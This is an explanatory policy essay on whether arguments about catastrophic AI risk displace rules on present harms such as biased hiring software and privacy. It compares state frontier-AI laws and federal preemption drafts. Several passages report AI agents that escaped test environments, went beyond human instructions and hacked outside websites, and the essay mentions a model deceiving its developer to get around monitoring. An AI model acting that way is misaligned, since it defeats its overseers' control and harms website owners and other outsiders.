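# AI safety arguments and the blocking of other AI regulation: catastrophic-risk oversight against rules on privacy, discrimination and other present harms

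## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would make the largest AI companies plan for catastrophes, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The draft would also override some state AI laws on other matters. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, these include a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data.

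Critics of the AI industry claim that arguments about AI safety, meaning the prevention of disasters, help to block regulation of other harms from AI, such as sorting job applicants unfairly or collecting people's photographs. The claimed effect is displacement, in which a safety law or argument removes, weakens or prevents a rule on another harm. In the United States, the rules at stake are mostly state laws. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts the number of AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 at more than 1,200, of which almost 150 became law. Congress has passed very little AI legislation, but federal law can cancel state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption.

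### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system contributes to mass death or very large damage. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must also come from help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades control. This definition would cover a chatbot that coaches an amateur through making a nerve agent, but not a lending model that wrongly turns down a million applicants, however much those people lose.

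The harm from that lending model is a present harm, meaning one that AI systems already cause to identifiable people. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database by copying billions of pictures from sites such as Facebook. By 2023 US police had run nearly a million searches with it, and a lawsuit over the copying ended in a $50 million settlement.

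"Present" is a better word here than the common "near-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, and that loss of control over AI could do serious damage within a decade. They also object to reserving "safety" for extinction, since a biased police tool is a safety matter for the people the police use it on. That objection is fair, but the narrow sense is the relevant one for this claim.

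A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The House draft sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The largest models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A small program that ranks résumés is not a frontier model unless its maker built it on one, so a law on frontier models can exclude a lot of consequential software.

The developer builds a model and the deployer uses it on people. If a bank buys a model to screen loan applications, the model's maker is the developer and the bank is the deployer. Much legislation relies on this distinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns on frontier risk among other things, thinks the distinction fails. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), ARI argues that deployers cannot repair a biased model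 because they have neither the training data nor the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. This is about right for most commercial models, but too strong for models whose weights anyone can download.

Automated decision rules are laws on the use of software to make decisions about jobs, loans, housing or benefits. They typically require notice, bias testing or a right to appeal. For example, an employer might have to tell a rejected applicant that a program scored them. Colorado passed the best-known American example in May 2024. Curl and Rozenshtein write that the law required developers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" against discrimination, with risk-management programs and impact assessments. It had still not taken effect when they wrote in March 2026.

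### The quarrel of 2023

The suspicion that safety talk crowds out other rules predates these bills. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to Bristow and colleagues, some of the sharpest criticism came from other researchers who also wanted to limit the damage AI does to society. These researchers said the letter focused on speculative dangers and overlooked harms the industry was already causing.

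Public debate soon split into two camps, "AI safety" and "AI ethics". People on the ethics side said that the safety side had better access to governments and was pulling money away from work on existing harms. They also said that some of the companies that had punished staff for raising questions of bias were now investing heavily in the problem of uncontrollable AI. People on the safety side answered that their critics offered insults instead of arguments, and that fixing bias while ignoring uncontrollable AI was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

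Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is a caricature, and they list many people who fit neither camp. But they do find a real disagreement about how likely it is that anyone will build autonomous agents that humans cannot control. Someone who puts the chance near zero, for example, will naturally look for another reason why companies keep bringing up the risk.

Bristow and colleagues state as fact that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. In their account, it makes a product sound powerful, which helps with investors and recruits, and it makes company executives the obvious experts to consult. It can also lead to burdensome rules that large firms can afford and small rivals cannot. Most relevant here, it lets a firm call for regulation of some future machine while avoiding rules on the technology it already sells, including rules on copyright and surveillance. But elsewhere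 in the same paper they list "whether companies benefit" among the questions on which people disagree. Treating the benefits as disputed is safer, because most of the argument infers what a company is getting from what would be useful to it, and that inference needs evidence.

The safety side replied that industry resists both kinds of rule. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, a newsletter article whose author identifies with the safety community, drew on reporting that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to stop strict safety rules on advanced AI. It noted that OpenAI had publicly said it wanted regulation but had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and that a trade association appeared to have killed a Connecticut AI bill. The safety and ethics camps, meanwhile, had both supported the AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI.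 Present harms can also serve as an excuse for avoiding safety rules. As an example, the article cited Nick Clegg of Meta, who had urged people to worry less about "speculative future risks" and more about current problems, such as detecting AI-generated content.

This reply works well against the idea that a safety lobby was defeating an ethics lobby while industry stayed out of it. It works less well against the narrower charge that an industry that fights every rule may still prefer one about catastrophic risk when it has to accept something.

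Part of the 2023 argument, that loss of control is a fantasy, is much harder to defend now. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the incident does not settle whether safety arguments displace other rules, because a true warning can do that just as well as a false one.

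### Three versions of the claim

People who say that safety arguments block other regulation can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning often does not support another.

The deliberate version says that companies or officials use safety as a pretext for blocking other AI rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, note that calling an argument pretextual can depend on intentions. That makes this version hard to prove. Public testimony is nearly worthless, since a sincere lobbyist and an insincere one would read out the same statement. Internal emails or an account from someone who was in the room would help. So would a pattern of conduct. A firm that cites catastrophic risk when it opposes a privacy bill, then quietly works against the catastrophic-risk bill too, partly reveals its motives. But a company that backs safety rules that cost it real money probably means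 at least part of what it says.

The structural version of the claim is that safety laws displace other rules whatever anyone intends, so it could be true even if every sponsor were sincere. Yew and Judge take roughly this approach when they study how privacy and safety techniques affect regulation, without arguing that the techniques fail to protect anyone. The evidence is the text of a law and what courts and agencies then do with it. To support the claim, a researcher has to identify the rule that disappears, show that the safety law removes it, and check whether anything replaces it.

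More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states made this kind of argument about the June 2026 draft, in a letter reported in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They said the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace the protections in them. The draft does contain a framework for catastrophic risk, but the complaint is fair for most of the other subjects. Trahan's office says that state laws on civil rights, consumer privacy and the use of AI would survive. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, is less sure in its analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, because many state laws put duties on both developers and deployers. Because the draft is not yet law, it can show how it would displace state laws, but not that it has done so.

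In the attention version of the claim, catastrophe may crowd other harms off the agenda because legislatures have a limited number of hearing days and foundations have limited budgets. This could happen even if nobody is lying and no statute is involved. Talk of catastrophe went up and bills on discrimination stalled, but this is weak evidence because the bills might have stalled anyway, through employers' lobbying or a change of government. Better evidence would show the same committee or funder moving from one subject to the other, or would come from experiments in which people read about catastrophe and then rate other harms. In 2023 the two camps disagreed about whether they were competing for the same resources, and Bristow and colleagues record that some on the safety side denied there was any imbalance.

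Evidence for one version of the claim does not establish the others. For example, a cynical company may use safety as a pretext for blocking other rules and fail to block any, while an honest legislator may write a safety law that accidentally nullifies a privacy rule.

### A test for particular cases

Most arguments on this subject are about a particular company, member of Congress or advocacy group. Four things must be true before we can say that actor used safety arguments against another rule.

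1. The actor invokes safety, in the sense of preventing catastrophe.
2. The actor supports some public oversight of catastrophic risk.
3. The actor opposes a rule on another harm.
4. The actor gives safety as a reason for that opposition, or trades one rule for the other.

The claim depends on a link between the two positions, since the same actor could hold both for unrelated reasons. Companies oppose rules that cost them money, and they would do so even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. In an invented industry of 20 firms, 16 oppose a law on hiring software and 10 support audits for catastrophic risk. If the two positions are unrelated, about 8 firms should hold both. A list of those 8 firms would show only that both positions are common, even though it would look damning.

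The clearest evidence of a link between safety arguments and the blocking of other AI rules would be a letter opposing a privacy bill on the grounds that it would interfere with safety work. A negotiation in which a company accepts audits on condition that the states lose some of their powers would also be evidence.

Obernolte and Trahan come close to meeting the test. Trahan's office defends cancelling the California training-data law by saying that the law burdens startups and open-source developers as well as the giants, which is an argument about cost. But the office adds that the draft would "concentrate transparency reporting at the frontier level", which looks more like swapping a duty to report on data for a duty to report on catastrophe. The successor bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, also joins the two aims. Obernolte's office says that it sets a national standard on catastrophic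 risk "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Putting both aims in one bill is some evidence of a trade. The evidence would be stronger if a participant said whose votes the safety duties had won.

Several safety groups plainly do not fit the charge, because they defend the state laws. ARI opposed the June draft on grounds of civil rights, labor and children's safety as well as frontier risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but still opposed the preemption. LawAI, a legal think tank, is a more mixed case. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as it stood. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers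 would be an excellent first step. The trade group NetChoice fits the 2023 reply better than the charge, because it welcomed the draft in general but complained about the "aggressive auditing regime", which is the safety part.

An actor can meet all four conditions of the test in good faith, since a privacy rule may get in the way of safety work. The question is then whether the actor's reason is a good one. The test will also miss a bargain that nobody wrote down or admitted to, and it is of little use for the attention version of the claim, where there may be no one who opposed anything.

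## What can the public control under a law on catastrophic risk?

Three American states have enacted laws on catastrophic AI risk. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to revise it. The revision, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois, so a large developer could hardly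 avoid all three states.

### What the three laws require

All three states use the same main definitions, and their thresholds for a frontier model and for catastrophe match those in the June 2026 House draft. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model, and later fine-tuning counts toward the computing total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All of the harm in a catastrophe must come from a single incident, and a fall in the value of shares does not count as harm.

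A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects model weights from theft. Before it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risk from models it uses only inside the company. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but they too must report serious incidents and may not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

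The states differ more on timing and enforcement. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which is the state's revised act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allow 72 hours.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
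|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
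| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel, right to go to court | No provisions | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

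The definition of "critical safety incident" is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it has led to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that escaped a test environment and broke into a stranger's website.

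California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a way Illinois goes beyond California. California's protection is stronger, because SB 53 itself lets an employee who suffers retaliation ask a court for an injunction and recover legal fees. An Illinois employee would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The special protection in both states covers only employees whose job is to manage these risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to use ordinary whistleblower law.

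Only Illinois requires audits. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement of California's law would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Audits partly address this problem, because an Illinois auditor will look at the company's records before anything has leaked.

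The auditor, though, mostly checks whether the company has done what its own framework promises. The company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how much protection is enough, so it can pass the audit by promising little and keeping that promise. It can later weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws lets an official stop a release because the model is too dangerous.

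There is a decent argument for this design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A legislature that had written its own capability test in 2023 would probably have had to rewrite it several times by now. The drawback is that the public has little say over what a company promises, even though it can hold the company to those promises.

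The penalties are also modest. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under these acts.

### A rejected applicant

Suppose a woman in Chicago applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor in 2028. The employer screens applications with software that a vendor built on a frontier model. The software gives her a low score, and the employer rejects her by email an hour later. She has the right experience, but her résumé has a six-year gap from raising children, and she suspects that the software marks people down for such gaps.

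SB 315 applies to the developer of the underlying model but not to the vendor or the employer, because neither of them trained a frontier model. The developer must have published a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on using it, and a way for the public to contact the developer. The applicant can read the report and write to the developer, but SB 315 does not require anyone to answer her.

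She cannot use the catastrophic-risk provisions either, because unfair rejections do not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, however many there are. The developer could comply fully with SB 315 while the hiring software kept rejecting mothers.

The Illinois Human Rights Act is much more useful to her. Since January 2026 it has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and it forbids them to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group. If women with career gaps lose out disproportionately, she can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights against the employer that made the decision, and may eventually go to court.

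Even so, the Human Rights Act would not help her much if the software had simply misread her dates of employment, because an error is not necessarily discrimination. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, addressed such errors by requiring employers using such software to give a rejected applicant the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce it. New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor test hiring software for bias and to publish a summary. California's privacy law lets applicants see and correct the personal information that larger businesses hold about them, but they can sue under it only over certain data breaches. Illinois lets people sue over face scans that a company takes without consent, which would matter if she had done a video interview. None of these four places provides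 all of these rights.

A safety law could still hurt her if it took away some of these rights, but the three state laws take away very little. Each has a savings clause, which keeps other laws in force, so the new duties add to existing ones and do not limit anyone's rights under existing law. Under the definition of displacement used for the wider claim, these acts are evidence that a legislature can regulate catastrophic risk without removing protections against other harms. The federal bills differ because they combine safety duties with preemption.

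The one exception concerns cities. California's act cancels local rules adopted since the start of 2025, but only those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois has a broader provision that reserves "the regulation of artificial intelligence frontier models" to the state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as stopping cities from regulating AI at all. That seems too strong, since the text refers to frontier models and a Chicago ordinance on hiring software would regulate employers. But a vendor whose product runs on a frontier model could try to argue that the provision blocks such an ordinance.

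Privacy and discrimination law would help just as little against a catastrophe. Suppose someone uses the same model to work out how to make a nerve agent. The right to appeal a rejection or correct a file would not help the future victims. A bias audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups, so a model could pass it while giving expert help with chemical weapons. The employer, which has most of the duties under hiring law, cannot remove that knowledge from the model. Frontier laws at least require the developer to have a plan and protect the weights before anyone is hurt.

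### Who decides, and who sees the reports

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for much more than these state laws provide. Their post, *Governance of superintelligence*, dealt with future AI systems far more capable than people. They suggested an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted "strong public oversight" of such systems and thought people around the world should decide democratically on the systems' limits, but admitted they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

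The same post said that companies and open-source projects should be able to build models below a capability threshold without licenses or audits, which it called burdensome. Critics can fairly point out that software well below the threshold could do a lot of damage to job applicants, but the post asked for an exemption only from the special regime for superintelligence, not from employment or privacy law. It also said that the international body should leave some questions to individual countries, such as what an AI may say. On its own, the post shows a company supporting oversight of catastrophic risk, but it does not show the company opposing a rule on another harm, so it fails the third condition of the test for using safety against other rules.

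Elected state legislators set the legal threshold for catastrophe and can change it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that put the threshold at 100 people and included a requirement, starting in 2030, that depended on outside AI auditors. The final law lowered the number to 50 and has no audit requirement. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It is not required to review the number of deaths, so changing that is up to the legislature. New York's new office has more freedom and can add reporting requirements through its own rules.

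The public will see much less than officials do. All three states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal models from public records laws. People outside government will get a yearly summary with the details anonymized and combined, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Anyone can report an incident, but officials only have to review reports from developers.

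Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help the next person who tries, and a developer that expects publicity may write vaguer reports. Secrecy is harder to justify for trade secrets, which companies may also remove from published documents. Companies must describe what kind of material they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois the auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the company may redact the copy of the audit report that goes to the state. A regulator may have to take legal action to find out whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

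New York gives its elected attorney general the main power to punish developers, but most of the information goes to an office under an appointed superintendent. The original RAISE Act would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a policy tracker's account. In the final version, the reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which only has to "consider" passing incident reports to the attorney general, even though the attorney general is the one who can sue a developer for failing to report.

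Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act, thinks the public should have more influence over AI in general. "Give the American people a say in how AI develops," he told *Fortune* (Gioino, 2026). He ran for Congress in 2026 on AI regulation and lost a primary in which outside groups spent more than $40 million, some of it from AI companies and executives who backed opposing sides. In September he launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that has raised $10 million and plans to work through existing organizations in 11 battleground states.

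Bores does not see safety and present harms as competing causes. He wants groups with different concerns to agree on a "shared floor" for an agenda, and he says the coalition behind the RAISE Act had 55 organizations, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. This is some evidence that catastrophic-risk bills need not crowd out other campaigns, although the resulting law covers only catastrophic risk.

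Polling supports Bores's view that people want AI regulation, but it supports him less clearly on what kind they want. Gioino cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. A legislator cannot tell from that question whether voters would rather have audits of frontier models or a right to appeal against decisions made by hiring software, and they may well want both.

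### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Older consumer protection law can also apply to AI safety incidents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers AI companies as well as other businesses. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that companies had disclosed in the preceding months that their AI agents had gone beyond human instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry had begun that summer.

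In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. One investigation can therefore cover both an escaped agent and the handling of customers' data. On the same day as the demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

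Consumer law has no computing threshold and no 50-death threshold. If a company advertised its agents as securely contained while it knew they were escaping, the FTC could call the advertising deceptive even if nobody was injured. The consequences could also go beyond a fine under SB 53. Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). None of the state frontier laws expressly empowers officials to demand a redesign.

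But the FTC is still investigating and has not shown that either company broke the law. Consumer protection law may also be hard to apply to every incident, since the owner of a website that an agent hacks may never have been the AI company's customer. Ordinary people cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they depend on the agency, which has wide discretion over whom to pursue. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

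Consumer law also works better when a company has made specific claims that an investigator can check. A developer that says almost nothing about safety is harder to accuse of deception. Frontier laws help because they require the largest developers to publish a framework and describe their risk assessments. An agency can then compare those statements with what the company did, even if it is unfamiliar with technical thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations.

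## How can a federal safety law cancel state laws on other harms?

The acts in California, New York and Illinois regulate catastrophic risk and leave other state protections almost untouched. A federal act on catastrophic risk, however, can also cancel state laws on hiring software or training data if Congress words it that way, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. In 2026, members of Congress and one AI company drafted several safety bills that would override state laws, and the drafts differ widely in how much state law they would remove.

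### How preemption works

In express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state laws it cancels. In implied preemption, the statute doesn't specify this, and a court infers the cancellation. Courts do this when a company cannot obey both laws at once, when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room (field preemption).

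The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favors preemption, argued that a bill directing federal agencies to develop "voluntary best practices" for AI would let them occupy the whole field and so cancel state AI laws by implication, which is called field preemption. The argument seems weak, since a company can follow voluntary advice and a state law at the same time. Still, a company could use it to challenge a state law in court even if Congress never wrote a preemption clause.

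A federal floor lets states set stricter requirements, while a federal ceiling forbids them. Suppose a federal law gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident and Illinois gives them 72 hours. Illinois could enforce its shorter deadline if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

Congress can also block state laws without setting a federal standard. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It offered almost no federal rules in their place, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters did not need a safety argument, but the 2026 drafts attach preemption to safety duties, which makes them relevant to the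 charge that safety displaces other rules.

Most preemption clauses come with a savings clause, which gives state law substantial but not complete protection. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued under state law because her 1987 car had no airbag. The federal auto safety statute had a savings clause preserving such claims, but the Supreme Court blocked the suit because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices and the claim would have interfered with that choice. A developer could make a similar argument against a state lawsuit that seemed to undercut a federal AI safety scheme.

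A sunset date ends the preemption after a fixed period. The state law normally isn't repealed in the meantime, so officials could start enforcing it again when the period ends. But the people the law protects still lose several years of enforcement, and Congress can extend the date.

### The wording of the clause

A preemption clause has to describe the state laws it cancels, and a change of two words can decide whether a law survives. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an analysis by a LawAI researcher, compares three phrases. A clause that cancels state laws "relating to" AI would cover any law connected to AI. A clause that cancels laws that "expressly" regulate a subject covers only laws that name the subject in their text. The federal law on spam email has a clause of this kind. The June 2026 House draft uses "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption statute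 contains.

Suppose a state required any company that offers a chatbot to children to keep it from encouraging self-harm. If Congress cancelled all state laws relating to AI, this law would be cancelled too. It would survive if Congress cancelled only laws that expressly regulate the development of AI models, because it never mentions development. If Congress instead cancelled laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, the outcome would be unclear, because the state law is about offering a chatbot, but a company may be able to comply only by retraining the model.

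Courts have usually judged such state laws by their effect rather than their label. Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, about a federal law that kept states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of certain pig meat, and argued that a rule on sales was not a rule on slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and because otherwise any state could escape preemption by rewriting its rules as sales bans. Bullock expects courts to treat AI laws the same way. A state law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop a model would probably be preempted, even if it is written as a rule on use.

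### The Great American AI Act draft

Under the June draft, states could not create, keep in effect or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note for companies that use AI, calls this preemption important but limited. It is limited in that laws on the use of AI would survive. But the draft defines development as whatever a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing the training objectives, fine-tuning the model and testing whether it is fit to release.

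The draft's preemption also covers more companies than its duties do. Most of the new duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the preemption covers the development of any AI model. A startup that trains a small model to rank résumés would have no safety duties under the draft, yet no state could make a specific rule about how it trains that model. The sponsors would not have needed such a broad clause to replace only state rules on catastrophic risk.

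The federal law would cancel California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan defends this by saying that transparency reporting would move to the frontier level. But its *Section-by-Section Summary* says the new federal reports would cover release date, languages, types of output, intended use, restrictions, risk assessments and mitigation, and does not list training data. An illustrator who wants some idea of whether a company trained its model on pictures like hers would lose the state-required summary, and even the largest developers would not have to give her a federal one.

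The same office says that the draft would also cancel part of SB 942, which makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would instead write voluntary standards, which may well be technically better than a state mandate but which companies could ignore.

Bullock thinks the draft would cancel much more, almost certainly including some California privacy regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's SB 189, the lighter law that replaced the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock also thinks it would almost certainly cancel a Texas law against developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Child safety laws on chatbots, such as Idaho's, might or might not survive.

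"Near-certain" seems too strong for some of these. Colorado's law and California's regulations deal with decisions about people, and a court could strike down the duties that bind developers while keeping those that bind employers. The savings clause for general laws should also protect ordinary civil rights and privacy law. Bullock's claim is stronger for laws written specifically for AI developers, because the clause does not cover those laws.

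The draft offers some protection against present harms in return. An employer planning a mass layoff would have to disclose if AI was a substantial factor and estimate the share of job losses it caused. The maximum fines for several kinds of fraud would double to $2 million. The draft has nothing comparable on discrimination or privacy. In exchange for their lost powers, the states would mainly get oversight of catastrophic risk: published safety plans, incident reports, fines of up to $1 million a day, and audits by licensed private firms called independent verification organizations. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have $100 million a year to run the system, up from about $15 million now.

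### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the preemption sharply in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23. The bill's preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and the reporting of incidents.

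This should keep the laws on the June list in force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, and California's training-data law is unrelated to that risk. The watermarking law is also outside the three covered subjects. The bill separately preserves general laws, state rules on how governments buy and use AI, laws protecting minors from AI, and civil rights and privacy rules on deployers. Whistleblowing is not a covered subject, and the bill has no whistleblower provisions of its own, so California's whistleblower protection for safety staff should also remain in force.

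According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a state could argue that SB 53 imposes no "new" obligations, because it took effect before Congress acted. A company could argue that the clause reaches beyond catastrophic risk, because the part on incident reporting mentions "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes.

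Suppose a state required developers to report when a hiring model was found to reject women at twice the rate of men. A developer might call that a safety incident to escape the state law. The bill's examples, such as stolen model weights and loss of control, count against this reading. In the long dispute over the word "safety", people who study discrimination have had good reasons for wanting it to cover biased software. In this clause, though, the wider meaning would give a developer its best argument against a rule on bias.

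The FRONTIER Act also has no sunset date. A state would lose less than under the June draft, but it would lose it permanently.

In exchange, the federal government would get much stronger powers over dangerous models. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, something no state law on catastrophic risk does. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order the developer to stop releasing it, using it internally or developing it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

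The FRONTIER Act would limit federal officials as well as states. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the bill, any federal restriction based on an imminent catastrophic risk would have to follow the bill's procedure, with written reasons and a hearing if the company asked for one.

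### Who has to test for bias?

The difference between the June and July texts is clearest in a rule on testing whether hiring software favors men. A state could require the employer to compare, once a year, how often the software selects women and men, or it could require the developer to run that comparison before releasing the model.

It matters in practice whether a law puts the duty on the developer or the employer. An employer with 20 female and 20 male applicants might find that the software passed 6 of the women (30%) and 9 of the men (45%), a gap that chance alone could easily produce. A developer that tested the model on 10,000 applications from each group and got the same rates would know that it had a problem. The developer can also retrain the model, while most employers can only stop using it. But the employer knows which jobs it is filling and where it set the passing score,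 so a good law might well put a duty on both.

The June draft should leave the employer's duty in force, because that duty regulates use. An employer that failed the test could comply without anyone retraining a model, by changing the passing score or buying another product. The draft would almost certainly cancel the developer's duty, because it defines development to include testing a model before release. It would not replace that duty with a federal bias test, because its audits deal with catastrophic risk.

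The state might try to get around this by banning the sale of hiring software whose model has not passed a bias test, since the draft preserves laws on the distribution of AI products. But like California's pork ban, this rule on sales would work as an order to the producer, and by Bullock's reasoning a court would cancel it.

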